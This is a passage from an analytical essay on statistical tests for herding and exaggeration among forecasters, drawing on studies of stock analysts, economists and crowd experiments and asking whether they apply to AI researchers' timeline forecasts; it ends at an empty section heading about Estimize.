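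One of the four forecasts above the consensus overshot, and so did one of the two below it. S is therefore (0.25 + 0.5)/2, or 0.375, and the regression slope for the same six is about 2.0. Both suggest herding, but six forecasts are too few to tell. *Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) gives the variance of S for honest forecasters in large samples as one sixteenth of the sum 1/(number above) + 1/(number below). That formula gives a standard error of 0.22 for these six forecasts. With a hundred forecasts on each side it would be 0.035, so an S below 0.43 or above 0.57 would be fairly convincing.

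Averaging the two shares protects the statistic from general optimism or pessimism. Suppose forecasters expect everything too early but neither herd nor exaggerate. Forecasts below the consensus might then fall short of the outcome 60% of the time, and those above it might overshoot 40% of the time. If 80 forecasts are below the consensus and 20 above, a simple count shows that 56% miss the outcome in the same direction as they differ from the consensus, which looks like exaggeration. S is still 0.5 because it averages the 60% and the 40% with equal weight.

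Bernhardt and colleagues also designed the test to cope with shared information and common shocks, and the same cancelling helps here. If a milestone arrives earlier than anyone predicted, all the forecasts above the consensus overshoot and none of those below it undershoot, so S for that question is exactly 0.5. Such a question doesn't produce a false sign of herding, but it gives no information about how people weighted their evidence. Much AI progress has surprised most forecasters, so many resolved questions could be of this kind.

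S is also less sensitive than the slope to a few extreme errors, but unlike the slope, it depends on how good people's evidence is. The table shows what each measure would be in a very large sample where everyone in a group behaves the same way.

| Private evidence | Behaviour | Error-to-spread ratio | Typical distance, in years | Slope | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As precise as the consensus | Herding, b = 0.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 2 | 0.35 |
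| As precise as the consensus | Honest | 1.0 | 7.1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| As precise as the consensus | Exaggeration, b = 1.5 | 0.3 | 10.6 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| One ninth as precise | Herding, b = 0.5 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 2 | 0.45 |
| One ninth as precise | Honest | 3.0 | 3.2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One ninth as precise | Exaggeration, b = 1.5 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 0.67 | 0.55 |

S is good for telling whether a group leans toward the consensus or away from it, but the slope is better for comparing groups. If newcomers have an S of 0.45 and veterans have one of 0.35, the two groups may still be herding equally, each halving its distance from the consensus. The newcomers' herding would then be harder to see in S because their evidence is weaker.

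### Forecasts that include a probability range

All four measures treat a forecast as a single number. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, a paper in *Management Science*, models experts who report a whole probability distribution. When they herd, they place the centres of their distributions too close together and report too much uncertainty.

The example shows why both might happen. The forecaster's honest prediction is centred 14 years away, with a typical error of 7.1 years. If she moves the centre to 17 years but keeps the same width, she gives too little probability to the early dates she considers likely. Widening the distribution partly corrects this. The normal distribution centred on 17 years that best matches her real belief has a typical error of about 7.7 years.

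The extra number also helps a reader tell herding from honest forecasting. Someone whose private evidence was one third as precise as the consensus would honestly forecast 17, with a typical error of 8.7 years. The herder gives the same date, but her range is narrower because she knows more. In the paper's model, when each expert gives one forecast, infinitely many combinations of evidence and herding could explain a set of single-number forecasts, but at most two could explain a set of distributions. Applied to economic forecasts collected by the European Central Bank and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the method suggests that experts put about 19% of their effort into making their forecasts similar.

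This method can be used before outcomes are known, and ESPAI already collects several points on each respondent's distribution. But it relies on people describing their uncertainty well. Someone who herds and is also overconfident might report a range of 7 years instead of 7.7, which would hide the widening. The question format also matters, because the 17-year gap between results from ESPAI's two ways of asking about HLMI is much larger than a difference of a year or so in the width of a range.

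### What can look like herding or exaggeration

Shared news mostly affects the two weaker measures. If everybody reads about the same breakthrough, their forecasts may all move to the same new date. The spread then shrinks, which looks like copying, and the distance from last year's consensus grows, which looks like boldness. Honest forecasts still have a slope of 1 against last year's consensus, because the forecasters could not have predicted their remaining errors. But the slope then reflects how they used both public news and private evidence, and it may not detect herding towards a consensus that formed after the news.

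A more serious problem arises when researchers calculate the consensus from forecasts that people had not yet seen. The obvious consensus in a survey is the average or median of all the answers, but everyone answers at about the same time. The average of many honest forecasts already includes all their evidence, so one person's distance from it reflects only the errors in her own evidence. The slope is then zero, and with evidence as precise as the consensus, S would be 0.75. Both results would suggest extreme exaggeration even though everyone is honest. Clements derives the same kind of failure for several tests used on economic forecasters. He proposes using an earlier consensus that the forecasters could certainly have known, which for a survey of AI researchers would be the published result of the previous round.

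Random error has a similar effect. Clements models forecasters who ignore one another but whose forecasts contain noise, which he defines as any differences between them that don't improve accuracy. These differences can come from carelessness, poor models, fixed differences in long-run outlook, or unequal consequences for being too early or too late. Noise moves forecasts away from the consensus without moving the outcomes, so the forecasters seem to exaggerate. If the honest forecaster in the example added a random error of typically 5 years, her slope would fall from 1 to 0.67, the same as if she deliberately made every deviation from the consensus 50% larger.

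Rounding is one source of such error, and rounding to the nearest ten years typically shifts a forecast by about 3 years. If that shift is unrelated to the forecaster's evidence, the slope falls to 0.86 for someone with evidence as precise as the consensus and to 0.55 for someone with evidence one ninth as precise. Newcomers with little evidence would therefore look like exaggerators because they prefer round numbers. Rounding can also make people look like herders. If the consensus is 20 years, many people with slightly different views will write 20.

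The people who remain in a field are a selected group. Suppose 100 bold and 100 cautious forecasters start out together, and employers later keep 40 of the bold ones and 80 of the cautious ones. Two thirds of the veterans will be cautious, compared with half of the newcomers, though no individual has changed. In AI the selection may go the other way, since people who expected little progress had less reason to stay during the slow years. If employers or audiences keep those whose forecasts came true, luck will also have contributed more to the veterans' records than to a newcomer's. Researchers can reduce the problem by following the same people from the start and including the forecasts of those who leave.

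### Age, entry cohort and calendar year

Even with a complete record of the same people, the effects of time in the field are hard to separate from those of the year of entry, because time in the field equals the year of the survey minus the year of entry. In a single survey, everyone with ten years' experience entered in the same year, so if they differ from newcomers, the reason could be their ten years in the field or the period in which they started.

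Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. Suppose two surveys produced these average forecasts, in years until some milestone.

| Survey | Entered in 2005 | Entered in 2015 | Entered in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 40 | 35 | |
| 2025 | 25 | 20 | 15 |

In both surveys, people with more experience gave later dates. At least three explanations fit every number exactly.

| Explanation | Effect of each further year in the field | Effect of entering a year later | Effect of each later survey year |
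|---|---|---|---|
| Experience makes no difference | 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Entry year makes no difference | +0.5 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Survey year makes no difference | −1.5 | −2.0 | 0 |

Depending on the explanation, a year of experience leaves forecasts unchanged, lengthens them by half a year or shortens them by a year and a half. More respondents or survey rounds would not show which explanation is right, because any steady trend in one of the three can be replaced by trends in the other two. The same problem arises if the researcher uses a measure of herding, such as b, instead of the forecasts.

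To get further, a researcher needs an assumption from outside the data, such as that people who entered in 2014 had the same outlook as those who entered in 2015. Sudden changes are easier to trace than steady trends. If people who entered after a particular breakthrough differ from everyone else, and continue to differ as they gain experience, entry year is the more likely explanation. Age has the same problem, since it equals survey year minus birth year. But people enter AI at different ages, so a survey can at least compare a newcomer of 50 with a newcomer of 25.

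### What AI timelines allow today

Without outcomes for HLMI or AGI, researchers can measure only the spread of the forecasts and their distance from an earlier consensus. Neither measure distinguishes forecasters who copy others from forecasters who lack private evidence.

Questions about nearer milestones have outcomes, but a researcher has to choose them carefully. If she asks in 2023 when AI will reach each of 39 milestones and checks in 2026, she will have outcomes only for those that arrived within three years. Leaving out the milestones that take longer tends to flatten the slope and make forecasters look as if they exaggerated. She can avoid this by asking for the probability that each milestone will arrive by a fixed date, because every question then has an answer on that date.

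The slope also works for probabilities. Suppose the consensus is 40% and a forecaster believes 60% but publishes 50%. Over many such questions, the milestones arrive 60% of the time, which is 20 points above the consensus, but her forecasts are only 10 points above it. The slope is 2, as before. S does not work in its usual form because each outcome is either 0% or 100%, so an honest forecast of 60% is too low in 60% of cases and too high in 40%.

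Forecasters may also behave differently on short-range questions because they expect to be scored, which gives them a reason to be accurate that they may lack when predicting a date in the 2040s. And many milestones depend on the same general advances, so 39 questions could provide far fewer than 39 independent pieces of evidence.

When a panel surveys the same people repeatedly, researchers can use a revision test, which does not require outcomes. It checks whether a forecaster's distance from the consensus predicts how she will later revise her forecast. If she is honest, it should not. Economists usually call a predictable move back towards the consensus herding, but if later forecasts are better informed, the move could also mean that her first forecast was too extreme. The slope and S would classify that first forecast as exaggeration, so the two kinds of test can lead to opposite conclusions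 about the same behaviour. Clements finds this conflict when forecasts contain noise: revision tests indicate herding and error-based tests indicate anti-herding, even though no forecaster in his model has seen anyone else's forecast.

The results of revision tests also depend heavily on the choice of consensus. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, found apparent herding among currency forecasters in nearly nine in ten cases when they used the current consensus, but in fewer than half when they used an earlier one. Infrequent updating can also look like herding. An AI researcher who hasn't thought about timelines for two years and then catches up on the news may move sharply towards the consensus because it contained information she lacked. Clements shows that the usual tests wrongly count such catching up as herding. This could matter a great deal for AI researchers,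 few of whom told Grace and colleagues that they had thought hard about when HLMI would arrive.

Another test looks at how the spread of forecasts changes with the number of forecasters. *Do financial analysts herd* uses a model in which forecasts move closer together as more people take part only if each person gains from being similar to the others. If they gain from being different, the forecasts spread out. A forecasting platform could supply the data without waiting for outcomes, but popular questions may differ from obscure ones in many other ways. A fair comparison would need the number of participants to change for reasons unrelated to the question.

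Random assignment avoids much of this problem. Marinovic and colleagues discuss comparing anonymous surveys of professional forecasters with surveys that publish names. A survey of AI researchers could randomly assign some respondents to answer under their own names and others to answer anonymously. Since the two groups would have equally good evidence on average, a difference in their distance from the consensus would have to come from being named. Randomising separately among newcomers and veterans could test whether career concerns affect newcomers more than veterans, or the reverse. The survey could also randomise who sees the consensus before answering, as *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* did with earnings forecasts. But a move towards the consensus would count as herding only if it was larger than people's own evidence justified.

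## Evidence from financial analysts and economic forecasters

Most of the evidence on how experience affects boldness comes from stock analysts and economic forecasters. They publish the same kinds of forecast year after year, the outcomes are usually known within months, and researchers can often trace their careers. None of the studies in this section covers AI researchers. New stock analysts stay closer to the consensus than veterans do, but among economists the effect of experience varies from survey to survey.

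### Stock analysts who are new to the job

The analysts in these studies work for brokerage houses, where they forecast companies' earnings and advise investors on which shares to buy. *Security Analyst Independence* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2004) explains why researchers mostly study the earnings forecasts. A company's earnings cover a fixed period, follow agreed accounting rules, are audited externally and are published promptly. A recommendation to buy often specifies neither the expected return nor the period, so researchers can't measure its error exactly.

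Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, asked whether employers give inexperienced analysts a reason to herd and whether those analysts respond to it. They first linked analysts' forecasts to later job losses. Brokerage houses were more likely to dismiss inexperienced analysts than experienced ones for inaccurate forecasts, and also for bold forecasts, even when the study controlled for accuracy.

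That control is important because an employer who cared only about accuracy would treat two newcomers with equally large errors alike, even if one had stayed close to the consensus and the other had departed from it. In the data, the one who departed from it is more likely to lose her job. We would expect this if employers think a mistake made alone is stronger evidence about an analyst's ability than a mistake everyone made, as they do in Scharfstein and Stein's model.

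Hong and his co-authors also found that inexperienced analysts deviated less from the consensus than experienced ones, were less likely to issue timely forecasts, and revised their forecasts more often. The smaller deviations fit Avery and Chevalier's prediction that newcomers will be cautious. They count against Prendergast and Stole's prediction that newcomers will exaggerate at first, although the frequent revisions fit the same paper's idea that people change their minds more freely early on.

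Inexperienced analysts might also be close to the consensus because they publish late. By the time a slow analyst publishes, the consensus reflects more news, so she has less to add. In the earlier example, if a forecaster's own evidence has a typical error of 10 years, her honest forecast would be about 7.1 years from a consensus that is just as precise. If she waited until the consensus was three times as precise, her honest forecast would be only 2.9 years from it. Her distance from the consensus would be the same whether she waited in order to copy or was just slow.

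Selection, however, makes the finding more convincing. The veterans were bolder, even though employers who get rid of bold newcomers should be left with mostly cautious veterans. Analysts therefore probably become bolder with experience. Some of that boldness may be honest, since employers also got rid of inaccurate newcomers and the survivors may have better evidence.

*Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) classifies a forecast as bold if it is above both the consensus and the analyst's own previous forecast, or below both, and as herding otherwise. This definition of herding is looser than the one in the worked example. Suppose the consensus is 20 years and a forecaster's previous figure was 25. If she moves to 21 because she believes 21, her forecast counts as herding. If she believes 14 but publishes 17, it counts as bold, even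 though she is holding back half of her disagreement with the consensus.

Analysts were more likely to be bold if they had more experience, a better record of accuracy or a larger employer, and less likely if they followed many industries. Following many industries leaves less time to learn about each company, so the last result suggests that boldness depends on private information as well as job security. Clement and Tse also found that bold forecasts were more accurate than herding ones, and that herding revisions were more closely related to the errors that remained afterwards. An honest forecast leaves no predictable error, so analysts seem to have used their information less fully when they moved towards the consensus.

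Mutual fund managers choose investments rather than publish forecasts, but their employers treat newcomers similarly. Chevalier and Ellison (1999), in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, found that a younger manager's job depended more on recent performance than an older manager's did. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less risk specific to individual shares. This seems to conflict with Greenwood and Nagel's finding that young managers favoured technology stocks during the bubble. Career concerns may make young managers cautious in ordinary years but fail to restrain their enthusiasm in a boom. Both studies use age, so they provide little evidence about people who become managers late in life.

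### When newcomers take risks and veterans play safe

Newcomers are less cautious in some situations. In *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, Yin and Zhang treat analysts as contestants for a public "All-star" ranking and for advancement within their firms. Using data from 1991 to 2007, they found that analysts who were behind partway through the contest period were more likely than those ahead to become bolder in the rest of it. The difference was larger near the end of the period and among inexperienced analysts.

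An analyst who is losing with two months left has little to gain from agreeing with the leaders, but a bold forecast gives her a chance to catch up. Yin and Zhang measured changes in boldness during a contest, so their result is compatible with newcomers being more cautious on average. It shows that a newcomer's behaviour depends on what she has to lose, and that low standing can make her either bolder or more cautious.

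*Changes to the Work Environment and Analyst Herding Behavior* (2026) found that analysts herded strongly after changing employer, possibly because the new workplace was unfamiliar, but found no significant effect on accuracy. Even an analyst with twenty years' experience may become cautious again if she feels she has to prove herself to new colleagues. If so, time with the current audience may matter more than total time in the profession.

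Herding did not make these forecasts less accurate, possibly because the analysts had previously exaggerated their differences from the consensus. In the worked example, the honest forecast of 14 has a typical error of about 7.1 years. The typical error is 7.9 years if the forecaster regularly adds half to the distance between her honest forecast and the consensus, and also if she regularly halves that distance. Switching from the first habit to the second would move her much closer to the consensus without changing her accuracy.

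Whether an analyst's forecasts are above or below the consensus also affects her career. Hong and Kubik found in *Analyzing the Analysts* that relatively accurate analysts were more likely to move up to a high-status brokerage house. Among equally accurate analysts, those who were optimistic relative to the consensus did better. If an analyst covered shares that her employer had underwritten (helped the company sell to investors), her career depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. The same shift occurred across the industry during the stock market mania of the late 1990s.

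An analyst 10% above the consensus did not face the same risk as one 10% below it, but a study that measures only distance from the consensus treats them alike. Career incentives have also changed since the period many of these studies cover. Francis and colleagues describe the April 2003 settlement in which ten large investment banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion and to stop rewarding analysts for investment banking business. Findings from the 1980s and 1990s may therefore overstate how much today's analysts gain from optimism.

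### Economists as they get older

Analysts who forecast companies' earnings can learn things about those companies that other analysts don't know, while economists who forecast growth or interest rates mostly use the same official statistics. *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (Lamont, 2002) is the main study of how these economists' boldness changes with experience.

Lamont assumed that a forecaster's reward falls as her forecast gets further from the outcome, and that it might rise, fall or stay the same as her forecast gets further from the average of everyone else's. If distance from the average didn't affect the reward, Lamont argued, forecasters would report what they believed and there would be no reason for their age to matter. If it did, age could matter in either direction.

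He tested this on the forecasts that *Business Week* published each year under the forecasters' names. The University of Chicago Magazine's *The Numbers Game* (1996) describes the sample as forecasts of unemployment, national output and consumer prices by 118 economists and 15 econometric models from 1971 to 1992. For output growth, forecasters moved another 0.22 percentage points away from the consensus with each additional ten years of experience. This is a fairly large effect, since growth is often only 2% or 3% a year.

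But much of the increase in boldness came from the 11 forecasters who founded consulting firms named after themselves. Their boldness rose sharply, while forecasters who stayed with one employer changed little over their careers. The University of Chicago Magazine quotes Lamont's explanation: "When you own your own firm, you just want publicity more." This supports the publicity model of Laster and colleagues. It also weakens the case that experience itself makes people bold, since a thirty-year-old who started such a firm might have behaved the same way.

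Lamont also found that bolder forecasts were generally less accurate, so accuracy got worse as forecasters became older and more established. Among stock analysts, Clement and Tse found that bolder forecasts were more accurate. The most likely reason is that a stock analyst who departs from the consensus may have learned something about the company that others don't know, while an economist who does so often has the same data as everyone else.

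Later researchers repeated Lamont's test on other surveys. Mitchell and Pearce (2004), in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates*, used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, which the newspaper runs every January and July and publishes with each forecaster's name and employer. Their data ran from 1982 to July 2002 and covered interest rates on Treasury bills and Treasury bonds and, from 1989, the dollar-yen exchange rate. They measured experience as the number of years since a forecaster first appeared in the survey, and boldness as the distance between her forecast and the average of the others, adjusted for the spread of opinion in each survey.

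Forecasters moved closer to the average the longer they stayed in the survey, but the effect was small. After ten years, an economist was about 0.04 percentage points closer to the average interest rate forecast than a first-time respondent, and a little less than one yen closer to the average exchange rate forecast. Economists whose firms were named after them were 0.13 to 0.22 percentage points further from the average than others, at least three times the effect of a decade's experience. This agrees with Lamont's finding about founders.

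The effect was similar when Mitchell and Pearce allowed for fixed differences between individuals. This suggests that the same people moved towards the average over time, and that the result did not arise only because bold forecasters left. The newspaper also did not drop people for poor records. But when Mitchell and Pearce examined frequent respondents individually, time in the survey had a statistically significant effect for only about a third of them. That effect was negative in most cases, and nobody became significantly bolder on all three questions.

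Anonymous surveys give a third set of results. In *Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997), Stark ran Lamont's test on a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia survey that does not reveal who made which forecast. The results contradicted Lamont's, and Stark argued that a difference between the two surveys' methods could explain both findings. Anonymity is the obvious candidate, since forecasters can't get publicity from forecasts that nobody can trace to them. Mitchell and Pearce report that Pons-Novell (2003) found no effect of age on unemployment forecasts in the Livingston survey, which is also anonymous.

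| Survey | Names published with forecasts? | Study | Change in distance from the average with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Business Week*, 1971–1992 | Yes | Lamont | Further away: 0.22 percentage points per ten years for output growth |
| *Wall Street Journal*, 1982–2002 | Yes | Mitchell and Pearce | Closer: about 0.04 percentage points per ten years for interest rates |
| Survey of Professional Forecasters | No | Stark | Contradicts Lamont |
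| Livingston survey | No | Pons-Novell | No effect found |

Anonymity can't explain everything in the table, because the two surveys that publish names give opposite results. Pons-Novell also found, as Laster and colleagues had, that forecasters in some industries were further from the consensus than those in others. If publicity were the only reason for those differences, they should have disappeared in the Livingston survey, which doesn't publish names. They may have persisted because economists who have already prepared a forecast for clients send the same figure to every survey. An anonymous survey would then collect forecasts made for a public audience.

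All these studies measure how far a forecast is from the average of forecasts made at the same time, which the forecaster had not fully seen. Even honest forecasters may move towards that average or away from it as they learn.

The earlier example of forecasters who start from a shared consensus with a typical error of 10 years shows why, assuming there are many of them and all are honest. Suppose most have private evidence one ninth as precise as the consensus. A newcomer with equally imprecise evidence will typically be 3 years from their average forecast. If experience makes her evidence as precise as the consensus, she will typically be 6.4 years from the average, because she now knows things that most of the others don't. If most forecasters instead have evidence nine times as precise as the consensus, a newcomer whose evidence is only as precise as the consensus will typically be 6.4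 years from their average. Once her evidence is as precise as theirs, she will typically be 3 years from it. Learning can therefore move an honest forecaster away from the average or towards it, depending on how precise the others' evidence is.

This could reconcile the *Business Week* and *Wall Street Journal* results without any career motive, but honest learners should become more accurate with age, and in Lamont's data accuracy fell. His results are better explained by founders wanting publicity. Honest learning could still explain the *Wall Street Journal* panel's results, since distances from the consensus alone cannot rule it out.

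### Cautious newcomers in a group that exaggerates

Studies that use forecast errors to separate herding from shared information contradict the claim that stock analysts as a group herd. The foreword to Francis and colleagues' monograph makes that claim about both recommendations and earnings forecasts. Hong and colleagues' results could also be read as showing that analysts as a group herd, and that newcomers herd most.

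Bernhardt and colleagues applied their overshoot statistic to analysts' earnings forecasts and found that analysts exaggerate their differences from the consensus. Their test allows for news that arrives during the forecasting period, which matters because newcomers tend to publish late. Zitzewitz reached the same conclusion in *Measuring Herding and Exaggeration by Equity Analysts and Other Opinion Sellers*, as did Chen and Jiang, who used a regression and a test based on probabilities.

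Newcomers can be closer to the consensus than veterans even when both groups exaggerate their distance from it. Studies of boldness compare forecasters' distances from the consensus, while studies of exaggeration test whether b, the factor by which a forecaster stretches or shrinks her honest distance, is above 1. The table gives two invented cases in which the consensus again has a typical error of 10 years.

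| Case | Group | Precision of private evidence, relative to the consensus | b | Typical distance from the consensus | Slope of outcomes on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career concerns restrain newcomers | Newcomers | Equal | 1.2 | 8.5 years | 0.83 |
| | Veterans | Equal | 1.5 | 10.6 years | 0.67 |
| Newcomers know less | Newcomers | One ninth | 1.5 | 4.7 years | 0.67 |
| | Veterans | Equal | 1.2 | 8.5 years | 0.83 |

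In both cases newcomers look more cautious than veterans, and a test on the whole group would find exaggeration. In the first case, newcomers exaggerate less because they have more to fear from dismissal, so their forecasts are closer to what they believe than the veterans' are. In the second case, newcomers exaggerate more, but they have so little evidence to exaggerate that their forecasts still end up near the consensus. A reader should trust newcomers' departures from the consensus more than veterans' in the first case and less in the second.

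Hong and colleagues' evidence on dismissals favours the first case, because it shows that newcomers had a reason to hold back. Chen and Jiang found that abler analysts were further from the consensus but exaggerated less, which favours the second case if experienced analysts are the abler ones. Both could be partly right. To find out, a researcher would have to estimate the slope separately for people with different amounts of experience and compare it with how severely their employers punish boldness.

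The exaggeration may have nothing to do with reputation. Ehrbeck and Waldmann (1996), in *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?*, tested a reputational explanation on forecasts of US interest rates. Under that explanation, forecasters who want to look able imitate the typical forecasting pattern of able forecasters, so their bias should lean towards the habits of those with the smallest errors. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that it leaned towards the habits of those with the largest errors, and concluded that the forecasters were more likely making sincere mistakes than managing their reputations.

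Forecasters can make the sincere mistake of reacting too strongly to their own information. *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2018) tested whether professional forecasters' revisions predicted their later errors. It found that individuals typically over-react to news, while the average forecast tends to under-react. Both can happen at once, as in the earlier example of ten forecasters, where each would honestly publish 14 years but their combined evidence pointed to about 9. If all ten over-react and publish 11, each has gone too far given what she knows, but their average is still about two years above the best estimate.

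Over-reaction is a serious alternative to career concerns as an explanation of how experience affects forecasts. If people learn from feedback to react less strongly, veterans will exaggerate less than newcomers, whatever their employers reward. The career concerns that Hong and colleagues describe would have the opposite effect, so a study that measured only the combined effect of experience could find no difference because the two had cancelled out.

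### Whether experience made these forecasters more accurate

Experience probably improved stock analysts' forecasts to some extent. *Do Security Analysts Improve Their Performance with Experience?* (Mikhail, Walther and Willis, 1997) found that analysts' forecasts became more accurate as they gained experience with a particular company. *Analyst Forecast Accuracy* (Clement, 1999) found that accuracy rose with experience and with the size of the employer, and fell as analysts covered more companies and industries. The results on employers and workload suggest that part of what looks like skill is time and resources. A veteran at a large brokerage may have assistants and fewer companies to cover than a newcomer at a small one.

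Dismissals complicate these results too. Employers dismissed inaccurate newcomers more readily than inaccurate veterans, so the average accuracy of each intake would improve over time even if nobody learned anything. Comparing newcomers with veterans in a single year therefore overstates the benefit of experience. Mikhail and colleagues avoided most of this problem by following the same analyst on the same company, but they could do so only for analysts who stayed long enough to follow.

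Economists who forecast financial markets seem to have gained much less from experience. Mitchell and Pearce studied 33 members of the *Wall Street Journal* panel who had answered at least twenty surveys, which takes about ten years. None of the 33 predicted the direction of the Treasury bill rate or the exchange rate significantly better than chance. Mitchell and Pearce also compared each economist's forecasts with a simple rule that the rate in six months would be the same as today. Eight of the 33 had smaller squared errors than this rule for Treasury bills, though none by a statistically significant margin. Nobody beat the rule for Treasury bonds or the yen, and about two thirds did significantly worse than it for bonds.

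In an efficient market, nobody should regularly beat the rule of predicting no change, but a forecaster who had learned from her errors could at least have done as well by using it. These economists saw the results of their forecasts published next to their names twice a year, and many still predicted movements that did not happen. Mitchell and Pearce suggest that forecasters may have incentives to predict large changes. If so, feedback won't eliminate the errors, because the forecasters aren't trying to minimise them.

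Individual economists among the 33 stayed above or below the average from survey to survey, and so did groups of economists with the same type of employer. Independent forecasters, for example, predicted lower interest rates than other economists. Mitchell and Pearce also describe an earlier study by Ito (1990), which found that economists at Japanese exporting companies leaned towards predicting a weaker yen and those at importing companies a stronger one. Both groups leaned towards the outcome that would help their employers. Lasting differences like these make some people look bold in every survey but don't make them better informed.

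The older forecasters in Lamont's study became less accurate, although Mitchell and Pearce note that the decline disappeared once he allowed for the behaviour of the self-employed. Experience seems to help when forecasters can gather their own information, get clear feedback and gain from being right, but a long career is weak evidence of accuracy when any of these is missing.

### What would have to be true of AI researchers

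The pattern among stock analysts would carry over to AI researchers only if people who can affect a researcher's career knew what she predicted. A brokerage house knows what its junior analysts have published, but an anonymous survey doesn't reveal who gave which answer. A researcher might still repeat a view she has already defended in public, as economists may do when they send one forecast to several surveys.

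Employers could learn from a young AI researcher's forecasts only if the forecasts were scored often enough. Analysts' forecasts are checked against a reported outcome after each quarter or year, and employers in Hong and colleagues' study punished inaccuracy as well as boldness. Employers can't judge the accuracy of a forecast of HLMI in the 2040s until then, so for now they could punish only its boldness. That might make new AI researchers more cautious than young analysts, since a lone dissenter can't hope to be proved right soon. Without feedback, AI researchers also have less reason than analysts to grow bolder with age. Many AI forecasts leave the target or the date vague, which makes them more like stock recommendations than earnings forecasts.

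Finally, the forecasts would have to affect the researcher's livelihood. Forecasting is a stock analyst's job, but universities and laboratories hire AI researchers mainly for their papers and the systems they build. A doctoral student who predicts 2035 when her supervisor predicts 2060 might be embarrassed, but she would probably still get her degree. The incentives are stronger for people who sell AI forecasts or commentary. Someone who runs an AI consultancy under her own name resembles Lamont's 11 founders, and the evidence suggests that her boldness would reflect a need for publicity more than her years in the field.

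Few AI researchers meet all these conditions, and anonymous survey respondents meet almost none. If newcomers in such a survey give forecasts close to the consensus, the analyst studies provide little reason to think they do so out of fear for their careers.

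## Experiments and platforms that show or hide other people's forecasts

Forecasters with no career at stake may still copy a number they can see. Researchers can test this by randomly splitting forecasters into two groups and showing only one of them a consensus of, say, 20 years. The groups have equally good evidence on average, and any news reaches both, so if the group that saw nothing forecasts 8 years and the other forecasts 17, the consensus caused the difference. Without that comparison, a cluster of forecasts around 17 could come from copying or from shared evidence. But 17 could still be either herding or an honest forecast, depending on how good the forecasters' own evidence was, so researchers need outcomes to judge whether the consensus influenced them too much.

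### Students who saw each other's guesses

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students sat in groups of twelve, could not talk, and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw no answers for two questions, the group's average answer for two, and everyone's earlier answers for the other two. They earned money for getting close to the truth, but not for agreeing with others or beating them, so they had no reason to misreport what they believed.

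When students saw other people's answers, the variance of the group's answers fell sharply, but the error of the group's average did not fall significantly. The correct answer also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. Students became more confident, although nobody learned the correct answer until after the fifth round.

Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, objected that the individual students had become more accurate. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, agreed, and pointed out that this follows from an identity:

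squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − diversity

If diversity falls and the error of the average stays the same, individual errors must fall. Here are three invented forecasts for a milestone that arrives after 12 years.

| | Forecasts, in years | Average | Average squared error of individuals | Diversity | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the average | 8, 14, 26 | 16 | 72 | 56 | 16 |
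| After moving halfway towards it | 12, 15, 21 | 16 | 30 | 14 | 16 |

The forecasters have more than halved their squared error, so they have some reason to feel more confident. But their average is no more accurate, and a reader who uses it may trust it more because the forecasts now agree. The range of forecasts has also narrowed, leaving the true value at its very edge.

The result depends partly on which average the students saw. Lorenz and colleagues showed them the ordinary average but judged the group by the geometric mean, which gives huge guesses less influence. Switzerland recorded 198 murders in 2006. The students' first answers had an ordinary average of 838, because a few guesses were enormous, and a geometric mean of 174. Most answers were too low, so the inflated average happened to move them towards the truth, and the group's error fell slightly. In surveys of AI timelines,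 a few answers of 500 years could inflate the average in the same way, but there it might move forecasts away from the truth.

First answers also seemed less diverse when students expected others to see them. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that students may have avoided answers that would look odd. If so, hiding the consensus doesn't make first forecasts fully independent when forecasters know others will see their forecasts later.

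### When seeing other answers helps

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, let people exchange reasons as well as numbers. University of Pennsylvania undergraduates answered 16 factual questions, discussed each one online for 90 seconds in groups of eight to ten, and answered again. A control group answered twice without discussion. Some discussion groups earned money for individual accuracy and others for the accuracy of the group's median.

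Under both payment schemes, second answers were significantly more accurate than first ones for 12 of the 16 questions. The control group did not improve significantly on any question. When asked for the height of the world's tallest building, which was 2,723 feet, students paid for group accuracy typically missed by 2,093 feet before the discussion and 948 feet after it. The control group's typical error fell only from 1,770 to 1,673 feet. Discussion also reduced the spread of answers for more than 80% of the questions.

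These accuracy figures are for individuals, and individuals improved in the Zurich experiment too, so the two results conflict less than they seem. But 90 seconds of discussion can reveal facts that an average doesn't show. If one student knows the height of a famous skyscraper, the others can use that fact directly.

Whether social influence improves a group's average estimate depends on people's initial estimates and on who revises theirs. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduces an earlier experiment's results with a mathematical model. In the model, the benefit of influence depends on the group's initial diversity and accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect depends jointly on the distribution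 of initial estimates and how far a few people dominate the network.

*Reply to Bruggeman* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) describes simulations in which the average can improve in networks that nobody dominates, if more accurate people give their own estimates more weight. Suppose that, of the three forecasters in the table, the one who said 14 stays put, the one who said 8 moves halfway to the average of 16, and the one who said 26 moves all the way. Their forecasts become 14, 12 and 16, and the average improves from 16 to 14. If instead the one who said 26 stays put and the one who said 14 moves all the way, the average worsens to 18.

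### Hiding forecasts on Estimize

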